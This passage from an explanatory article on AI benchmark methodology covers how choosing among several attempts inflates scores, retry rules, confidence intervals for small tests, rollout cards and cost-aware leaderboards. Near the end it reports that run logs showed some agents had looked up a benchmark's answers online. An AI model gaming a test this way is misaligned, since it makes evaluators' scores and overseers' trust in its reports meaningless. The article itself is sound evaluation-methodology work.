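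4. Have independent graders mark all the attempts in random order, without telling them which ones the person or the system picked.
5. Report the average score of a single attempt, the score of the system's pick, the score of the person's pick and the perfect-selector score, along with the computing cost and the human hours.

The rule for when to retry a run can change a score by several points. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 32 tasks of making scientific programs run faster. In the current version, they replace a run if the infrastructure or the connection to the model fails, and they count the new result whatever it is. If the agent causes the failure, for example by running out of time, the failure counts.

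A third kind of failure, in which the provider's safety filters stopped a run, was harder to classify. This happened in three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs. Liu and colleagues counted them as zeros, which gave the agent 59.4%, and also reported its score of 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Counting the stopped runs as zeros and excluding them are both defensible, but a developer who chose between them after seeing both scores would be selecting a result.

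The person must also choose before the graders report their results, or their score could match a perfect selector's. Having several people choose independently helps, because one unusually good or careless expert could account for most of the difference between the human and system scores.

Marking every attempt is the most time-consuming part of the comparison. At the pace of First Proof's second-round referees, marking five attempts at each of ten problems would take up to about 75 person-days. Evaluators could reduce this to at most about 45 person-days by marking only the system's pick, the person's pick and the first attempt at each problem. That would still measure what the person added. However, it wouldn't show what a perfect selector would score, and it would estimate pass@1 less precisely because it uses one unselected attempt per problem instead of five.

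### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, evaluators follow this procedure on 100 problems, with five attempts at each. Each attempt costs $4, having the system compare its attempts costs another $1 per problem, and an expert takes two hours per problem to choose one.

| Answer put forward | Correct | Computing cost | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at random | 30% | $400 | None |
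| The system's pick of five | 45% | $2,100 | None |
| The expert's pick of five | 62% | $2,000 | 200 hours |
| Any correct attempt among five | 83% | $2,000 | Requires a perfect selector |

The expert's pick scores 32 points more than a random attempt. The system could have gained 15 of those points by itself, and human choice adds the other 17, which takes about 12 hours of expert time for each additional problem solved. On another 21 problems, the expert chose a wrong answer even though the five attempts included a correct one.

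A rival system that solves 40% in a single attempt is 10 points better than the developer's system on single attempts. It is 5 points behind when the developer's system chooses among five of its own attempts, but its computing cost is about a fifth as much if its attempts also cost $4. If the developer publishes only the 62%, the rival will look 22 points worse.

The 83% assumes that all the problems are equally hard, so the gain on a real benchmark would usually be smaller.

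### When only the selected result is public

If the only score a developer publishes is the expert's 62%, readers can still work out the minimum and maximum number of underlying attempts that could have been correct, as long as they know there were five attempts per problem.

On each of the 62 solved problems, at least one of the five attempts was correct, so at least 62 of the 500 attempts were correct, or about 12%. On each of the other 38 problems, the expert's pick was wrong, but the remaining four attempts could all have been right, so at most 462 attempts were correct, or about 92%. If the expert chose no worse than chance, the maximum falls to 62%.

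For a selected score S and n attempts per problem, this gives

S/n ≤ share of attempts that were correct ≤ S

The upper limit depends on the choosers having done at least as well as chance. The range describes the attempts in this test, and another set might give a somewhat different share. If the developer doesn't state n, the lower limit could be close to zero.

No conversion factor can narrow this range. If all five attempts at each problem succeed or fail together, a selected score of 62% means that 62% of single attempts were correct. If each solved problem had exactly one correct attempt, the same score means that only 12% of single attempts were correct. Someone who divides every selected score by the number of attempts assumes the second case without evidence.

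OpenAI's five claimed First Proof solutions are even harder to interpret, because the number of attempts is unknown and the model was changing. If there were three attempts at every problem, between 17% and 50% of the attempts would have been correct, assuming that all five claims are right and the people choosing among the attempts did no worse than chance. Even then, the range wouldn't describe any one version of the model.

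If an autonomous system scores higher than one whose answers a person selected from several attempts, and both were graded the same way on the same problems, selection can't explain the lead. The autonomous system probably also has the higher single-attempt score, provided the lead is larger than chance would explain. If the autonomous system scores lower, either system could be better.

Testing a second system only on the problems that the first one solved is also misleading. Feng and colleagues ran Gemini Deep Think on the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Deep Think solved eight, even though it used the same base model as Aletheia and about twice as much computing. This suggests that Aletheia's harness helps, but the comparison favours Aletheia because it included only problems Aletheia had solved.

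If two identical systems each have a 10% chance of solving any of 100 problems, the first will solve about ten. The second, tested only on those ten, will solve about one and look ten times worse. A fair test would run both systems again on the 13 problems, or compare them on all 700.

### How little ten problems can show

Even a perfectly designed test leaves a lot of uncertainty if it has only ten problems. A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to show this. For m problems, an observed share x and z = 1.96, its limits are

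[x + z²/(2m) ± z√(x(1 − x)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m)

The interval contains every true success rate that would be reasonably compatible with the observed result.

| Correct out of ten | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 | 72% to 100% |

The more familiar method relies on the central limit theorem and takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For ten correct answers out of ten, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though ten problems are too few to remove all uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this method for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

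A Wilson interval treats the problems as a random sample from a larger set, but First Proof's problems weren't chosen at random. It also doesn't correct for selection, no matter how many problems there are.

The intervals for OpenAI's five claimed solutions and DeepMind's six in First Proof's first round overlap almost completely. The five problems that only one company claimed to have solved split three to two, the closest split possible, so this result gives no reason to think that either system is better.

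Comparing problem by problem can also reveal differences that aren't clear from separate intervals. In the worked example, the intervals overlap, at 36–55% for the system's pick and 52–71% for the expert's. But both choose from the same attempts, so the comparison depends only on the problems where one is right and the other wrong. Suppose the expert alone is right on 22 problems and the system alone on five. If the two were equally good at choosing, a split this uneven would occur well under 1% of the time.

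With ten problems, the expert would have to be right and the system wrong on at least six, and the reverse could not happen on any, to reach the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the example's 17-point advantage with 80% probability would take about 80 problems. Tests on research mathematics are therefore probably too small to measure the effect of human selection precisely, but they can still show what happened on each problem.

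Accelerate Bench shows that 32 tasks may not be enough to rank systems either. When Liu and colleagues accounted only for variation between tasks, they could tell apart 64 of the 120 pairs of agents. Scores also varied when the whole test was repeated, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. The grading was slightly inconsistent too, with ten of 173 programs changing between correct and incorrect when they were judged a second time.

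### Labels and cards for AI-assisted mathematics

Several groups have proposed ways to report more about how a result was produced. Feng and colleagues suggest giving AI-assisted mathematics two ratings. The first rates the result's importance from 0 to 4. The second rates autonomy: H for primarily human work, C for a collaboration in which both sides were essential, and A when the AI generated the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

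These autonomy levels would not have revealed the selection in First Proof. Someone who picks the best of 20 finished proofs contributes no mathematics, so the chosen proof could still get an A. Readers learned more about selection from OpenAI's short statement that people had chosen among a few attempts than they would have from this rating.

Feng and colleagues also propose human-AI interaction cards, which summarise the main prompts and the system's responses. One card covers a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo and shows that Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas. It doesn't mention that other models had received the same prompt, or that the two mathematicians found only Aletheia's output useful. Both facts are in a footnote.

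The suggested minimum disclosure is the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new insights, which leaves out failed attempts. The cards would be much more useful for judging selection if they also gave the number of attempts, the systems tried and the name of whoever chose the result. The only evidence of adoption is cards for three papers involving the DeepMind team or its collaborators, and Feng and colleagues leave any wider standard to mathematicians.

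### Publishing the full record

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes publishing the complete record of each agent run, called a rollout. A rollout card contains the agent's actions, the environment's responses and any failures. It also includes a "drops manifest", which lists what the score left out, and the rule used to calculate the score from the runs.

An audit of 50 popular software repositories for training and testing AI systems found that none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. The auditors also rescored two sets of published results on SWE-bench Verified and found that such omissions can matter. One agent led the other by 15.6 points when missing answers counted as failures, but by 13.3 points when they were excluded.

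Changing the definition of success had a larger effect. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the same submissions scored 34.2% when success meant beating the median entry and 13.3% when it meant reaching gold-medal standard. On τ-bench, which tests how agents use tools, a different grading method changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These changes didn't involve selecting among attempts, so knowing how many attempts a developer made is not enough to compare two scores.

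A complete set of rollout cards would have revealed OpenAI's human selection and let outsiders grade the discarded proofs. But Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the cards don't prevent selective reporting. Readers can't tell if a developer never recorded an attempt. Registering planned attempts in advance would help. So would having outsiders run the system, which First Proof's organisers did from the second round. So far, the evidence that the cards are used consists of the team's own software and 21 sets of exported records.

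### Reporting the median run

Evaluators can also reduce the effect of selection by using a rule that doesn't favour the best result. In the first version of Accelerate Bench, eight agents ran three times on each task, and Liu and colleagues reported the run with the median reward. Four other agents ran only once because of the cost.

The median rule gave GLM-5.2 a score of 19.9%, above its three-run average of 17.8%, and Hy3 a score of 9.8%, below its average of 11.8%. Across all eight agents, the reported scores were on average only about 0.2 points above the run averages. Picking the best run for each task would probably have added 6 to 11 points, judging by how much the rewards varied.

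The average of several attempts is a better estimate of pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, than the median is. If a system solves a pass-or-fail problem 30% of the time, the median of three attempts is a pass only 22% of the time. If the success rate is 70%, the median is a pass 78% of the time.

The current version of Accelerate Bench avoids the problem by scoring one run per task. Liu and colleagues also say they release every run, including failed and replaced ones, which would make any hand-picking visible. Developers who publish results elsewhere don't have to follow these rules.

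### Comparing systems at the same cost

More attempts cost more money, so comparing systems at equal cost can show whether one seems better only because it had more attempts. Kapoor and colleagues argued for this in 2024, after comparing three elaborate coding agents with simple strategies on HumanEval. One strategy called GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests, and raised the temperature slightly each time.

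This strategy was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the three elaborate agents cost over 50% more than this strategy, and the third cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that one can't identify progress from accuracy alone, because "scientifically meaningless methods such as retrying" can improve it.

*AI Agents That Matter* recommends plotting accuracy against cost. The most useful systems are those for which no alternative is both cheaper and more accurate. These systems form the Pareto frontier. A developer who makes 20 attempts per problem can still publish a high score, but the chart will also show that the score cost about 20 times as much as a single attempt would have.

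This proposal has the clearest evidence of adoption. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built a common harness that records the money and tokens each agent uses. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000, and published all the logs. Their leaderboard is now the official one for two of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and ScienceAgentBench.

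Their results show that higher spending often brings no benefit. The most expensive model was on the Pareto frontier for only one benchmark, and more reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. The logs also showed that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online, which could not be detected from score and cost alone.

The leaderboard's team ran the agents itself, so developers couldn't pick the best answers by hand. But this approach doesn't work for a system that outsiders can't run, such as the unreleased model OpenAI used for First Proof.

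The leaderboard's costs also cover only computing. If evaluators plotted the earlier worked example this way, the expert's pick would appear cheaper and more accurate than the system's, at $2,000 for 62% compared with $2,100 for 45%. Including the expert's time, at $100 an hour, would add $20,000 to the cost of the expert's pick.
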